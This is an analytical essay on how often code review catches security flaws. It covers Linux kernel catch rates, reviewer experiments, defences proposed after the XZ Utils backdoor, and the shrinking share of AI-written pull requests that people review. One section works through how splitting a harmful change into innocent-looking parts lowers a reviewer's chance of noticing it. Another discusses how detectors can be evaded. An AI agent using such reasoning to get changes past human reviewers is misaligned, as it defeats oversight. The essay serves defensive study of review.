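| What the error involved | Why it is hard to see | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | For comparison with the harder cases below | 56.6% |
| Error paths | The code runs only after something else has failed | 42.0% |
| Aliases | Two pointers lead to the same memory, so freeing it through one affects the other | 38.4% |
| Implicit release | A function frees memory although its name doesn't suggest it | 36.3% |
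| Concurrency | Two pieces of code can run at the same time, in an unpredictable order | 19.4% |

By this count, maintainers missed more than four in ten of the baseline errors and about four in five of those that involved concurrency.

CVE-2019-19528, a concurrency error that Wu and Lu describe, shows how hard a flaw can be to spot in review. Two functions in a device driver used the same record, and a lock kept them from changing it at the same time. A patch moved one line, which marks the device as gone, up one place, from just after the lock to just before it. One function could then free the record while the other was still using it. To notice this, a reviewer had to consider both functions running at the same time, although the patch changed only one of them.

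Implicit release is hard for a different reason. Wu and Lu counted 457 kernel functions that free memory, and more than half have names without an obvious word such as "release". The line that caused CVE-2019-12819 called one with no such word in its name.

They also measured how long merged errors went unfixed. Concurrency errors lasted longest, followed by errors in error paths. Maintainers caught errors in error paths more often than errors involving aliases or implicit release. But code that runs only after a failure seldom runs in tests, so an error there that gets past the reviewer is unlikely to be noticed later.

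The percentages are less precise than they look. Wu and Lu give the underlying counts only for errors that involve an indirect call, where the program chooses which function to call while it is running. Maintainers caught five of the nine such errors, which is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 21% to 86%. The baseline catch rate of 56.6% may also be too high. Wu and Lu left out errors found by fuzzing when they compared how long errors survived, and they don't state whether they also left them out of the baseline. If they did, some merged errors are missing from the total.

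As far as anyone knows, these were honest mistakes, and maintainers made them too. Maintainers write nearly half of the kernel's minor patches, and they wrote 37.3% of the minor patches in Wu and Lu's set that introduced known vulnerabilities. Their patches seem somewhat safer than other people's, but not by much.

The paper's authors withdrew it in April 2021. The Linux Foundation had asked them to, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. Critics objected to the live experiment on maintainers, but the catch rates came from counting old patches, which deceived nobody. The withdrawal is therefore a weak reason to reject those rates, though the missing counts are a good reason to treat them as rough.

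### Whether the true rates are lower

The true catch rates could be higher or lower than the ones Wu and Lu report. They call their rates upper bounds because some merged errors are still undiscovered. But they almost certainly also failed to find some of the errors that maintainers kept out, and counting those would raise the rates.

Review can stop a flawed patch without leaving a clear record of the flaw. A maintainer may reject the patch because its description is poor, or never answer it. Another may write only that the locking looks wrong, and someone searching the archive for use-after-free errors could easily miss that message. Sometimes the author spots the error after a reviewer's question and sends a new version without mentioning it. The error stays out of the kernel in all of these cases, so a count that omits them makes review look worse than it is.

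The effect depends on which group has the larger gap. Suppose the researchers found a share *a* of all the errors that review stopped and a share *b* of all the errors that maintainers merged. Then:

true ratio of caught to merged = reported ratio × *b* / *a*

If *a* and *b* are equal, the reported catch rate is right, however many errors are missing from both groups. A rate of 56.6% means about 1.3 caught errors for each merged one. As an invented example, if the researchers had found 80% of the caught errors but only 50% of the merged ones, the true catch rate would be about 45%. With the shares swapped, it would be about 68%. So the reported rate is an upper bound only if the researchers found at least as large a share of the caught errors as of the merged ones, and the paper doesn't establish that.

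The claim is more convincing for concurrency errors. Because these took the longest to find, many that maintainers merged in 2018 or 2019 were probably still undiscovered when the count ended in August 2020.

### The second look at 435 commits

The re-review that followed the dispute in April 2021 offers some evidence about how many merged errors stay hidden. Kernel developers examined 435 commits from people connected with the University of Minnesota. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the breakdown from Kees Cook's email to the kernel list:

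- 349 commits were correct.
- 39 were incorrect and still needed fixing.
- Later commits had already fixed 25.
- 12 no longer mattered.
- 9 dated from before the research group existed.
- 1 author asked the developers to remove a commit.

If the 25 fixed commits count as faulty, 64 of the 413 commits in the top three categories (15.5%) were faulty when a maintainer merged them. This is the share of accepted patches that were faulty. To work out the share of faulty patches that reviewers accepted, one would also need to know how many faulty patches from the same people the maintainers turned down. The faults also varied in kind, and many may have been much less serious than a use-after-free.

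The breakdown is more informative about what happens after a merge. Before the re-review, developers had fixed 25 of the 64 faulty commits, or 39%. If merged use-after-free errors are fixed at a similar rate, Wu and Lu's count would have missed more than half of them, which supports their view that the true catch rate is lower. But memory errors get special tools and a lot of attention, so people probably find them faster than the average fault. Nobody has a comparable figure for the caught errors that the count missed.

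The researchers who wrote the faulty patches hadn't noticed the problems either. Before the board reported, Lu wrote in a letter that LWN (2021) reproduced that 190 of the group's patches were "all correct--as far as we can discern" when they were sent. He was probably sincere. The re-review covered a larger set of 435 patches, so it doesn't directly show how many of the 190 were faulty.

The second look was very different from ordinary review. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* quotes a message in which Kroah-Hartman thanked more than 80 developers for their help. These developers knew they were looking for mistakes. A kernel developer commenting on LWN's notice of the board's report explained that Kroah-Hartman had prepared a patch to revert each suspect commit and dropped it if a reviewer found the original valid. Reviewers therefore had to decide whether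 to keep a commit whose removal was already drafted. Few projects could review every incoming patch this way.

### Ordinary mistakes and planted ones

Mistakes that passed ordinary review are better evidence of miss rates than the three planted patches, mainly because there are many more of them. Maintainers also reviewed them as part of their normal work.

The maintainers rejected all three planted flaws, which is compatible with these miss rates. Wu and Lu placed the flaws in error paths, and at the historical catch rate for flaws there, maintainers would reject all three about 7% of the time.

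Ordinary mistakes are an imperfect guide to deliberate attacks because an attacker, unlike an honest author, can look for a place where reviewers do badly. The concurrency rate may therefore be a better guide to a skilled attacker's chances than the baseline.

Wu and Lu add that an attacker whose patch fails can just try another. At the baseline catch rate, the chance that at least one of three flawed patches gets through is 82%. This assumes maintainers review every patch as if it came from a stranger, but they may ignore a sender who has already aroused suspicion, as "James Bond" did. An attacker can change names, but then loses any reputation built under the old one.

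### Experiments with the same code and many reviewers

Historical records can't show how many competent people would have spotted a particular flaw, because usually only one or two people reviewed the patch. Researchers can find out by giving the same faulty code to many reviewers.

Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, studied manual reviews of web applications that contained SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker type database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. The reviews were not very effective, according to a summary by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*. Edmundson and colleagues warned that a project might need several reviewers to find one vulnerability, which could make manual review too expensive to be practical.

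For their own experiment, Braz and colleagues recruited 146 volunteers, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers told them only that the study was about ways to improve code review. Each volunteer reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines that let employees manage their holidays. For 80 volunteers, chosen at random, the change contained an SQL injection flaw. For the other 66, it accepted a negative number of days when an employee bought extra holiday, so the company would pay the employee instead of charging them. The volunteers could see all the code needed to spot either flaw.

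Of the 80 participants, 52 (65%) found the SQL injection. Only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the negative-number flaw; the paper's text gives 18%, which doesn't match its counts. Both flaws come from trusting input without checking it. But SQL injection appears in textbooks and jokes, so many of the reviewers knew what it looks like, while the other flaw required them to think of the attack themselves.

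Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen more people found the SQL injection and seven more found the negative-number flaw. Even then, 60 of the 146 participants never found the flaw in the change they reviewed.

The change also contained an ordinary bug, which the researchers had planted to check whether participants were making an effort. Some who missed the negative-number flaw said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. An attacker could exploit this confusion by leaving a small, obvious fault for the reviewer to find. However, finding the ordinary bug was not significantly related to finding the vulnerability, so the explanation may have been partly an excuse.

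### Telling reviewers to look for security faults

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether instructions given before a review help reviewers find flaws. Its 150 participants read 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. If a database error occurred, the code wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, which specialists have long considered unsafe.

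One group received no special instructions. The others learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two of those groups also had a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items chosen for this change.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
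| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that a short instruction made participants eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the ratio of people who found the flaw to people who missed it, with and without the instruction. In terms of probability, instructed reviewers were about fifteen times as likely to find the logged password and almost three times as likely to notice MD5.

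Adding a checklist to the instruction made no significant difference, even though both checklists included items that pointed to the flaws. The one uninstructed person who found the logged password said their employer, a bank, sends emails warning about this kind of logging. Others in the uninstructed group said they had focused on things like structure and readability, or had assumed someone else would assess security.

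These results suggest that, if people missed flaws independently, there would be a better than 90% chance that at least one of four instructed reviewers would find the logged password. Without the instruction, it would take about 75 reviewers to reach the same chance. Both estimates are optimistic, because developers with similar training tend to overlook similar things.

The experiments probably make reviewers look worse than they are in one respect, because the volunteers had no stake in the code and had never seen it before. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more attentive when reviewing changes to their own projects. But in other respects the task was easier than real review. The participants could see the whole flaw, while the reviewer of the patch behind CVE-2019-12819 needed to know about code elsewhere in the kernel.

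Every participant received faulty code, so the experiments can't show how many false alarms instructed reviewers would raise about harmless changes. They also don't show how long the effect of an instruction lasts, and reviewers who see the same reminder above every patch may soon stop reading it.

More recent evidence comes from real review comments instead of staged tasks. A research paper reposted on HackerNoon describes a 2023 study of packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser. Developers recognised certain familiar security problems but were relatively ineffective at identifying security issues overall. Older work cited by Braz and colleagues found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, concerned possible security flaws. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many flaws the code contained.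 They also cite a study of more than three thousand open-source projects which concluded that review does reduce security bugs, so it can be worthwhile even if reviewers miss a large share of flaws.

### A harmful change in five parts

Every rate so far applies to a flaw that a reviewer could in principle have spotted in the change under review. An attacker who can send several changes can instead divide the harmful work so that no single change contains it. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how much this could matter.

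Suppose that a reviewer who saw the whole harmful change at once would flag it 60% of the time. Suppose also that the reviewer queries 2% of changes that look innocent, perhaps because something is unclear. The attacker splits the harmful change into five parts that all look innocent. The chance that the reviewer queries at least one of them is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096, or about 10%

The 60% is invented, but it is close to the baseline catch rate in the kernel and to the share of volunteers who found the SQL injection. The 2% is a guess, because none of these studies measured how often reviewers question harmless changes.

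A query about one part of a change is also less likely to expose an attack than a query about the whole change. The whole diff contains the harm, so a careful second reading may reveal it, but a single part may be harmless on its own, and the author can give a sensible answer about it. If only one query in four led the reviewer to uncover the plan, the attacker's risk of discovery would be about 2.5%.

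Among 100,000 honest changes, or roughly eight kernel releases, the reviewer would query 2,000. A single five-part attack would add 0.1 queries on average, so only about one query in 20,000 would concern the attack. The reviewer could not tell that query from the others, because the attacker's changes would draw queries for the same reasons as honest ones.

A stricter reviewer who queried 10% of innocent-looking changes would have a better chance, 41%, of querying at least one of the five parts, but would also send 10,000 queries to honest contributors. In a project like XZ Utils, where patches were already waiting for one person's spare time, that many queries would probably have stopped work.

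Each extra part is another chance for a reviewer to raise a query, so an attacker would want the smallest number of parts that lets each one look ordinary. With ten parts, the chance of at least one query rises to 18%, and at 46 parts it passes the 60% that the undivided change would have faced.

The formula assumes independence, meaning that a query about one part doesn't change the chance of a query about another. That is doubtful if one person reviews all five parts, because parts that suit the reviewer's blind spots will tend to go through together. In the extreme case, the reviewer would query all five or none, and the chance of any query would fall to 2%. If each part has a 2% chance of being queried, the chance of at least one query can't exceed the sum of the five chances, which is 10%, so independence is already close to the best case for the reviewer. Independence is more plausible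 if five people each review one part, but then none of them sees enough to connect the parts.

Another assumption is that the parts look as innocent as honest changes. If the reviewer queried each one 17% of the time, splitting would give the attacker no advantage over sending the whole change at once. The last part is the most likely to stand out, because it completes the vulnerability. Suppose the reviewer catches that part 19.4% of the time, the kernel's historical rate for concurrency errors, and queries the other four at 2% each. The chance of any query or catch is then about 26%, well above the 10% for five parts queried at 2% each but less than half the 60% for the whole change.

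The formula's most important assumption is that the reviewer does not remember earlier parts. A reviewer who does remember them may grow more suspicious with each one. If the chance of a query doubles each time, from 2% for the first part to 32% for the fifth, the chance of at least one query is about 51%, and splitting the change gains the attacker very little.

A reviewer's memory can also help the attacker. If each harmless-looking part makes the reviewer trust the author more, and the chance of a query halves each time, the overall chance of a query falls to about 4%. Something like this seems to have happened at XZ Utils, where the oddities in Jia Tan's earlier tarballs had all proved harmless.

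## Checks that look beyond the single change

Splitting a harmful change into parts helps the attacker because reviewers judge each part alone. Other checks examine something larger, such as a finished release, a compiled library or everything one contributor has done. After the XZ attack, researchers and Linux developers argued about which of these checks would have stopped it. Most of their answers are informed guesses, since an attacker who faced a different check would have planned around it. Lins and colleagues, who analyzed the attack stage by stage, call their conclusions speculation and expect other attacks to remain possible even if projects follow all their advice.

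### Building from the repository

The altered build script was only in the release tarball, so a distribution could have avoided it by building from the repository instead. Its packager would download the source code as of the release, run Autotools to create the build scripts, and compile the result. For version 5.6.0, this produces a library without the backdoor. The two malicious test files are still present, but the build never opens them.

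Debian already did part of this. Adrian Bunk (2024) pointed out in *New supply-chain security tool*, an April 2024 post to Debian's developers' mailing list, that Debian had rebuilt the generated build files when it packaged the backdoored versions. The altered helper file still remained. Jones told other Fedora developers that the attacker had given it the version number 30, while Gnulib's latest was 3. The tool that regenerates these files won't replace a copy with a higher number unless somebody deletes it first. Regeneration would therefore have removed the trigger only if the packager had also deleted the files that the repository lacked.

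McVittie (2024), in the same thread, noted that Debian has traditionally told packagers to preserve the build files that a project ships. He thought it was fair to ask whether deleting them, as a "nothing up my sleeve" measure, would now be worth more than following the rule. Theodore Ts'o pointed out a practical risk in regenerating them: newer versions of Autotools sometimes produce a faulty configuration script, and the fault can be subtle. Colin Watson asked Ts'o when this had last happened to him, since Watson hadn't had the problem himself for well over a decade.

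Packagers also had a security reason to prefer the tarball. Bunk, whom kpcyrd quoted, described Debian's preferred form of source as a release tarball signed by the project's developers. The archive that GitHub generates doesn't have their signature, so a packager who uses it has to trust GitHub. The signature protects users from somebody who breaks into the download site, but not from a malicious holder of the signing key.

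Lins and colleagues examined roughly 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on and found that only 10 used the archive generated automatically from the project's repository. They could not trace the exact source of nine. The remaining 42 or so used separately prepared tarballs, some from sites unconnected with any repository. A few mature projects, including the mail server Postfix, publish no repository.

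XZ Utils is also hard to build from its repository because other software needs it so early. NixOS builds its whole system from a small set of starting programs, and it needs xz to unpack the source archives of other packages. Building xz from the repository requires Autoconf, the part of Autotools that writes the configuration script, but Autoconf itself depends on xz. Malka (2025) explains in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that the ready-made tarball avoids this circular dependency. Malka, a NixOS developer, was surprised to find that his distribution had shipped the malicious version for this reason, although the backdoor was inactive there.

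### Comparing the tarball with the repository

A distribution can keep the tarball and look at what it adds. Debian packagers can do this with git-buildpackage. It imports the project's tagged commit, puts the contents of the tarball on top, and records the difference as a separate commit, which is empty if the two match.

The Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen concludes that a diligent packager using this method would not have noticed the XZ backdoor (*Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, Optimized by Otto, autumn 2025). He compares the tarball with the repository for version 5.8.1, a legitimate release that Collin signed in April 2025. The tarball adds more than 80,000 lines, including 26,434 in the configuration script alone. Someone who made the same comparison for 5.6.0 would have had to notice a few dozen malicious lines in a similar amount of text.

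The comparison would also have shown the altered helper as an entirely new file, because the repository had no copy of it. New Autotools files are common, so this would not have seemed strange. The best clue was the version number, which kept the file in the build. Kekäläinen thinks a very experienced Autotools user might have noticed that the number was far too high.

A script could have compared the helper with Gnulib's copy instead of a person having to read it. The check would have raised some false alarms, since maintainers and distributions legitimately modify certain helper files, but it would have reduced the 80,000 lines to a short list. Kekäläinen considers comparing such files across packages an unreasonable amount of work. That is probably true if people do it by hand, but less clearly so if a program does it for every package.

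Like Kekäläinen, Malka rejects a plain comparison of the two sources because legitimate tarballs often differ from the repository. He mentions a better arrangement at PostgreSQL, whose developers made their tarball builds repeatable. Anyone can run the same steps on the repository and should get an identical archive, so any difference needs an explanation. However, each project has to do this work itself, and a malicious maintainer has no reason to.

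### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if the same source code, compiled under the same conditions, always gives the same output, bit for bit. Several people can then compile the source independently and compare their results. If one build machine has added something to the program, its output will not match the others. Making a build reproducible takes effort, because compilers and packaging tools tend to record details such as the time of the build in their output.

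An ordinary reproducible build would not have exposed the XZ backdoor. The malicious instructions were in the source tarball that every builder started from, so every Debian machine would have built the same backdoored library, and comparing the results would have revealed no difference. Lins and colleagues say that reproducibility does not help when the tarball is already compromised.

Malka builds the library once from the tarball and once from GitHub's archive, keeping everything else the same, then compares the results. Legitimate additions such as manuals and ready-made configuration scripts make the archives differ, but shouldn't affect the compiled library. If the compiled libraries differ, something in the tarball has altered the program.

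Malka tried this on the backdoored release, and the two libraries were identical because the malicious script had detected no Debian or RPM package build and stopped. He then set the variable that indicates an RPM build and ran the test again. This time the libraries differed. The one from the tarball was 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 for the other, and contained an extra function already known from studies of the backdoor.

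This is the most useful experiment on any of these checks, but Malka admits that NixOS would not have discovered the backdoor without his change and that his title is "a little bit catchy". If Debian or Fedora had run the same comparison under its normal build conditions, the backdoor would have been active in one build and missing from the other. The method would very likely have worked without anyone having to read the build script.

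This check requires software that builds reproducibly. Malka rebuilt the core packages from 17 NixOS versions dating from 2017 to 2023, and xz was reproducible in all of them. In 12 of the versions, one or two other core packages were not reproducible. These were usually the same packages, such as the GCC compiler until 2021. A distribution could apply the check only to packages with a good record of building reproducibly.

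The two builds must also be independent. In NixOS, the tarball version of xz helps build the system that later compiles the repository version, so a sophisticated enough backdoor could corrupt the second build to make it match. Malka thinks such an attack would be extremely complex. An attacker could defeat the comparison much more easily by committing the trigger to the repository, because both builds would then include it.

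### Signed records of each step

A provenance record lists the source a piece of software was built from, the build steps, and who or what carried them out. The party responsible for each step signs the record for that step, and users check the chain of records before they accept the software. The SLSA framework sets graded requirements for such records. Lins and colleagues discuss in-toto, a related system in which a project assigns each step to particular people and then verifies that the chain has no gaps.

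They combine this with a transparency log, a public list of every published release. Each entry would contain a fingerprint of the release and a reference to the exact source version. If somebody stole a maintainer's key and published a false release, the real maintainer could see an unexpected entry in the log. A release missing from the log would also be suspicious.

Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer of XZ Utils, and no one had stolen a signing key. An accurate record of how version 5.6.0 was packaged would have shown that Jia Tan did it on their own computer. Users would have verified that record successfully, just as the distributions verified the signature.

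Provenance, the signed record of how a release was built, would have helped if distributions had also required releases to be built in a particular way. Lins and colleagues suggest that hosting sites encourage projects to make release tarballs on an automated service, following instructions kept in the repository. If distributions had required this, Jia Tan could not have added a file by hand without breaking the provenance chain or changing the public instructions. The protection comes from restricting who may build a release, and the signed record makes it possible to enforce that restriction.

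### A second approver

GitHub lets a project block any change until another authorised person approves it. With that setting on, someone else would have had to approve the malicious test files. The setting would not have covered the build script unless the project had also required a second person to build or check each release.

A second approver still sees only one part at a time. In the earlier example of a harmful change split into five parts, adding a second independent reader raises the chance that at least one part is queried from about 10% to only 18%.

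An attacker with two accounts can also submit a change from one and approve it from the other. "Hans Jansen" supplied the ifunc patches, and Jia Tan merged the last of them. If Jansen had held approval rights, the two accounts could have approved each other's work, and the record would have shown two people. Lins and colleagues describe how the Tor anonymity network avoids relying on a single person. A small, hand-picked group known to the community runs its central servers, and decisions need a majority. The drawback is that the group stays small.

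Developers of larger projects also worry about the work of reviewing code. In *Security warning about xz library compromise*, a discussion among developers of the GNU compiler tools, Sandra asked whether they had enough people to vet every commit, including those from designated maintainers. Users of the same code could share this work. Lins and colleagues mention Cargo Vet, which checks outside code against audits by people a project trusts, so many projects can rely on one careful review.

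### Keeping test data away from the build

A library can be compiled without the sample files used to test it. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) uses XZ as its main example of what happens when the build can read those files. It proposes running each phase in a sandbox with access only to what that phase needs. The altered build script then can't find the "bad" sample during configuration, so it has nothing to unpack and the library is built without the backdoor.

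This would have stopped the attack even if nobody had recognised the malicious script as harmful. Debian could still run the tests, because the build system can make the samples available again once the library is built. Kekäläinen defends running them as a way of catching faults on many kinds of computer.

If the files that the build doesn't read had been removed, the attacker would have needed to hide the code in one that it does read. The main difficulty is finding out which files those are. A reader commenting on LWN thought that removing everything else would make things considerably harder for future attackers, but expected that working out the minimum for each package would be long, hard work, with a person confirming the results.

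Lins and colleagues also suggest committing the commands that generate the test files, instead of the files themselves, and running them when the tests start, so that reviewers have something they can read. This wouldn't work for test files made by hand.

### Fewer dependencies, or more distance from them

The systemd change would have kept liblzma out of sshd even if nobody had discovered the backdoor, but it protects only that route. Programs that install software use XZ compression, and so does the kernel, so the attacker's code would still have run in many places for a legitimate purpose.

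Where a program does need a library, it can run the library in a separate process with few permissions. Android did this with its media decoders after the Stagefright vulnerability, and web browsers isolate many of their components. The XZ backdoor worked by changing a table in sshd's memory, which code in a properly isolated process could not have done. Lins and colleagues think the slowdown from isolation is manageable and that the larger obstacle is redesigning each program, since no general tool does it automatically.

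### Comparing how two versions behave

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors by running a program and monitoring its behaviour. Lily feeds generated inputs to a new version of the program for ten minutes and records which kinds of system call (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file) each input triggers. It raises an alarm only if an input triggers a combination that is unusual for the new version and that the old version did not produce from the same input. It then points to the changed lines involved.

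In tests on 13 open-source projects, Lily detected an average of 90% of the 13 backdoored commits and 83% of the 50 backdoored releases. It raised false alarms on 0.2% of safe commits and 4.3% of safe releases. At 4.3%, a distribution that checked 1,000 safe releases would have to investigate about 43 false alarms. That is tolerable if each report narrows the search to fewer than a dozen lines, as it did in the tests.

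Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily would probably have prevented three real incidents. XZ is not one of them, probably because its backdoor ran only inside sshd. A test that feeds compressed files to liblzma would never have activated it, and a test of sshd would have needed the affected library, the distribution's modifications and a startup environment with no signs of debugging. The researchers also considered attackers who obstruct the fuzzing or split a backdoor into segments, and found that evasion takes substantial effort and is not guaranteed to work.

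### Reviewing one contributor's changes together

A project can also review everything a person has done as a whole. *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* lists several of Jia Tan's actions together: altering the security policy, disabling the Landlock sandbox, redirecting the fuzzing reports and pressing distributions to take the new release. Each had an explanation, but together they show one person repeatedly reducing the chance that others would find or contain a fault.

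What such a review finds depends on when it is done. When Collin made Jia Tan a maintainer in late 2022, a reading of Jia Tan's whole record would have found little besides useful fixes. A review shortly before version 5.6.0 would have found the fuzzing changes and five new binary samples without a test. Much of the evidence was in other projects' records, so a reviewer who read only the XZ repository would not have seen the request to OSS-Fuzz. Jia Tan's record would also not have included the ifunc patches, because they came from Jansen.

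It is also easy to read too much into such a list afterwards. Collin thinks the shorter security policy may have been innocent, and an honest maintainer with a long record will have a few odd changes too. Kokkonis and colleagues mention a machine-learning approach that searches a repository's history for suspicious patterns, which they say still raises many false alarms. Reviewing the whole record seems most useful when someone gains new power, or after some other warning.

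| Check | Effect on the XZ attack | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Build from the repository | Leaves out the altered build script, so the test files do nothing | The same script committed to the repository |
| Compare tarball and repository | Lists the altered script among the differences | Its purpose, unless a reader or a comparison with Gnulib picked it out |
| Ordinary reproducible build | None | The backdoor, because every builder starts from the same tarball |
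| Build from both sources and compare libraries | Reveals the altered library under Debian or RPM build conditions | A backdoor that stays inactive during the check or is in both sources |
| Signed provenance | Blocks the hand-made tarball, if distributions require automated releases | A malicious act by the authorised signer, if they don't |
| Second approver | Gives someone a chance to question the test files | The script added during packaging, or an accomplice who approves |
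| Test data kept out of the build | Stops the script from finding the hidden code | Code hidden in files that the build needs |
| Needless dependency removed | Closes the route into sshd | Attacks on programs that do need liblzma |
| Behaviour of old and new versions compared | Probably none | Code that runs only inside sshd |
| One contributor's record reviewed | Shows a pattern of weakened checks | Jansen's patches, and the script inside the tarball |

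### Whether visibility is enough

Several of these measures would force the attacker to put everything in the public repository. In April 2024, kpcyrd, a contributor to Arch Linux, announced backseat-signed, a tool for checking the source archives that distributions use. In the discussion that followed, kpcyrd (2024) argued in *New supply-chain security tool* that Debian should stop treating pre-generated build files as source, and that it would be a win if a future Jia Tan had to commit the backdoor to the repository "for everybody to see".

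Bunk answered by attaching the altered helper file. It is a little over a hundred lines long and in the form a developer would edit, so kpcyrd's objection to generated files didn't apply. Bunk asked kpcyrd to find and describe the malicious part without looking up anyone else's explanation. Then he asked whether kpcyrd would have found it without knowing something was hidden there.

The second question is harder, because reviewers notice far fewer faults when nobody has told them to look for any, as Braz and colleagues found. The attacker's lines were hard to understand even for Bunk's readers, who knew the file was malicious, and a reviewer in February 2024 would have had no such warning.

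Yet kpcyrd's point still holds, in part because people can investigate a repository without understanding every line. If Jia Tan had committed the helper, a colleague could have asked why the project had started storing a file that its ignore list excluded. More importantly, when the Valgrind errors appeared in Fedora, developers could have bisected the history, building packages from successive commits until the errors began. Those builds would have needed the RPM conditions that activate the script, but developers could then have found the malicious commit without understanding it.

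Debian's developers were still arguing about this in January 2026. Ian Jackson, who works on tools for uploading packages from Git, said that importing tarballs spares the attacker a more visible and riskier step, though he accepted that "we can't be sure how much it would have helped". Kekäläinen (2026), who quoted him in *Include git commit id and git tree id*, expected that an attacker facing a distribution that ignored tarballs would have committed both parts of the attack. He pointed out that the half that was in the repository had gone in unreviewed and unchallenged.

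That is good evidence about XZ Utils, where the attacker was in charge and few others were watching. It doesn't show that the helper script would have escaped notice in the repository as well as the test samples did. A reviewer could have tried to work out what the script did, while the test samples were unreadable by design. Moving the script into the repository would probably have made the backdoor modestly easier to detect and the damage much easier to trace afterwards.

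### The cost to maintainers

Most of these checks need somebody to do the work for years without finding anything. According to the blog post bentsukun.ch (2024), Michał Zalewski, a security researcher who writes as lcamtuf, said that looking after a finished project is about as interesting as watching paint. XZ Utils was largely finished. A rule that requires two approvers depends on finding two people who want the job, when it was already difficult to find one.

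Money would help somewhat. Lins and colleagues argue that paid maintainers would have more time for review, have less reason to hand sensitive tasks to strangers, and be more expensive to bribe. But payment alone doesn't produce a second person who understands a compression format. Without such a person, a project under pressure may satisfy the rule by approving everything, which takes time and gives false assurance.

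Checks that a distribution can automate burden volunteers less. The distribution can build a library from two sources or hide the test files without help from the project's maintainer, whether honest or malicious. People would still have to investigate when the results differ, and those people are scarce too. McVittie noted that checking licences alone already limits how much software Debian can ship.

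### What projects have adopted

Kekäläinen's audit, the clearest measurement of change at Debian, found that 93% of Debian's source packages had their packaging files on its Git server by October 2025. The figure does not measure how many of them Debian builds from the original project's repository. Important packages such as Bash and Coreutils were missing from the server, Debian's policy did not require Git, and developers could upload a new version without recording it on the server.

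The server's copy may differ from what Debian ships. When Kekäläinen compared the two for XZ, he found different timestamps in the change log, which he attributed to a harmless mistake by the packager. The tag2upload service, which lets developers upload a package by signing a version in Git, was gaining users. But he knew of no automatic check in Debian that its source archives came from the original projects. He had seen packages whose maintainers made the archive by hand because that was easier than configuring the tools.

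XZ Utils still publishes tarballs with generated files. Since version 5.8.1, they have included a genuine copy of build-to-host.m4, the helper that the attacker altered. The project's repository also lists checksums for its releases, so users can detect if somebody later replaces a published archive. These checksums would not have exposed the 2024 backdoor, because the tarballs already contained it when they were released.

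Malka submitted a change to NixOS that would add his comparison for xz, and proposed extending it to the other packages that NixOS has to build from maintainers' tarballs. If a comparison failed, NixOS would hold back its next update until someone had investigated the difference.

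## Human review of code written by AI agents

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes changes over many steps. On GitHub, agents usually propose changes as pull requests, the site's version of patches. A pull request shows reviewers the diff, a description and any discussion. At some companies, agents now write most of the new code, and people mainly direct the agents and review the code.

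Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Much of a reviewer's work, however, depends on the number of lines.

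Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). All three companies sell coding tools, and they may measure the share differently. The share was much lower elsewhere at the start of the year. A study in *Science*, described by Fortune in January 2026, estimated that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions on GitHub in the United States. Anthropic reports in an analysis of how people use its agent Claude Code that the proportion of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, although people may still write most of the code in many of those projects.

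### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed an unnamed software company as its developers took up AI tools. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI tools. They used colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months to estimate how much output would have changed anyway.

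In early 2025 the average active developer at the company wrote 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI by then, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. Some of the increase in pull requests came from company-wide trends, and He and colleagues' main estimate of the gain from AI use is about 1.5 times. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

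The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
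| Only human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total was growing too. For every 100 pull requests the company had before the increase, it later had 310, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. Human reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, roughly 65 instead of 39, but this increase was far too small to keep up with the growth in pull requests.

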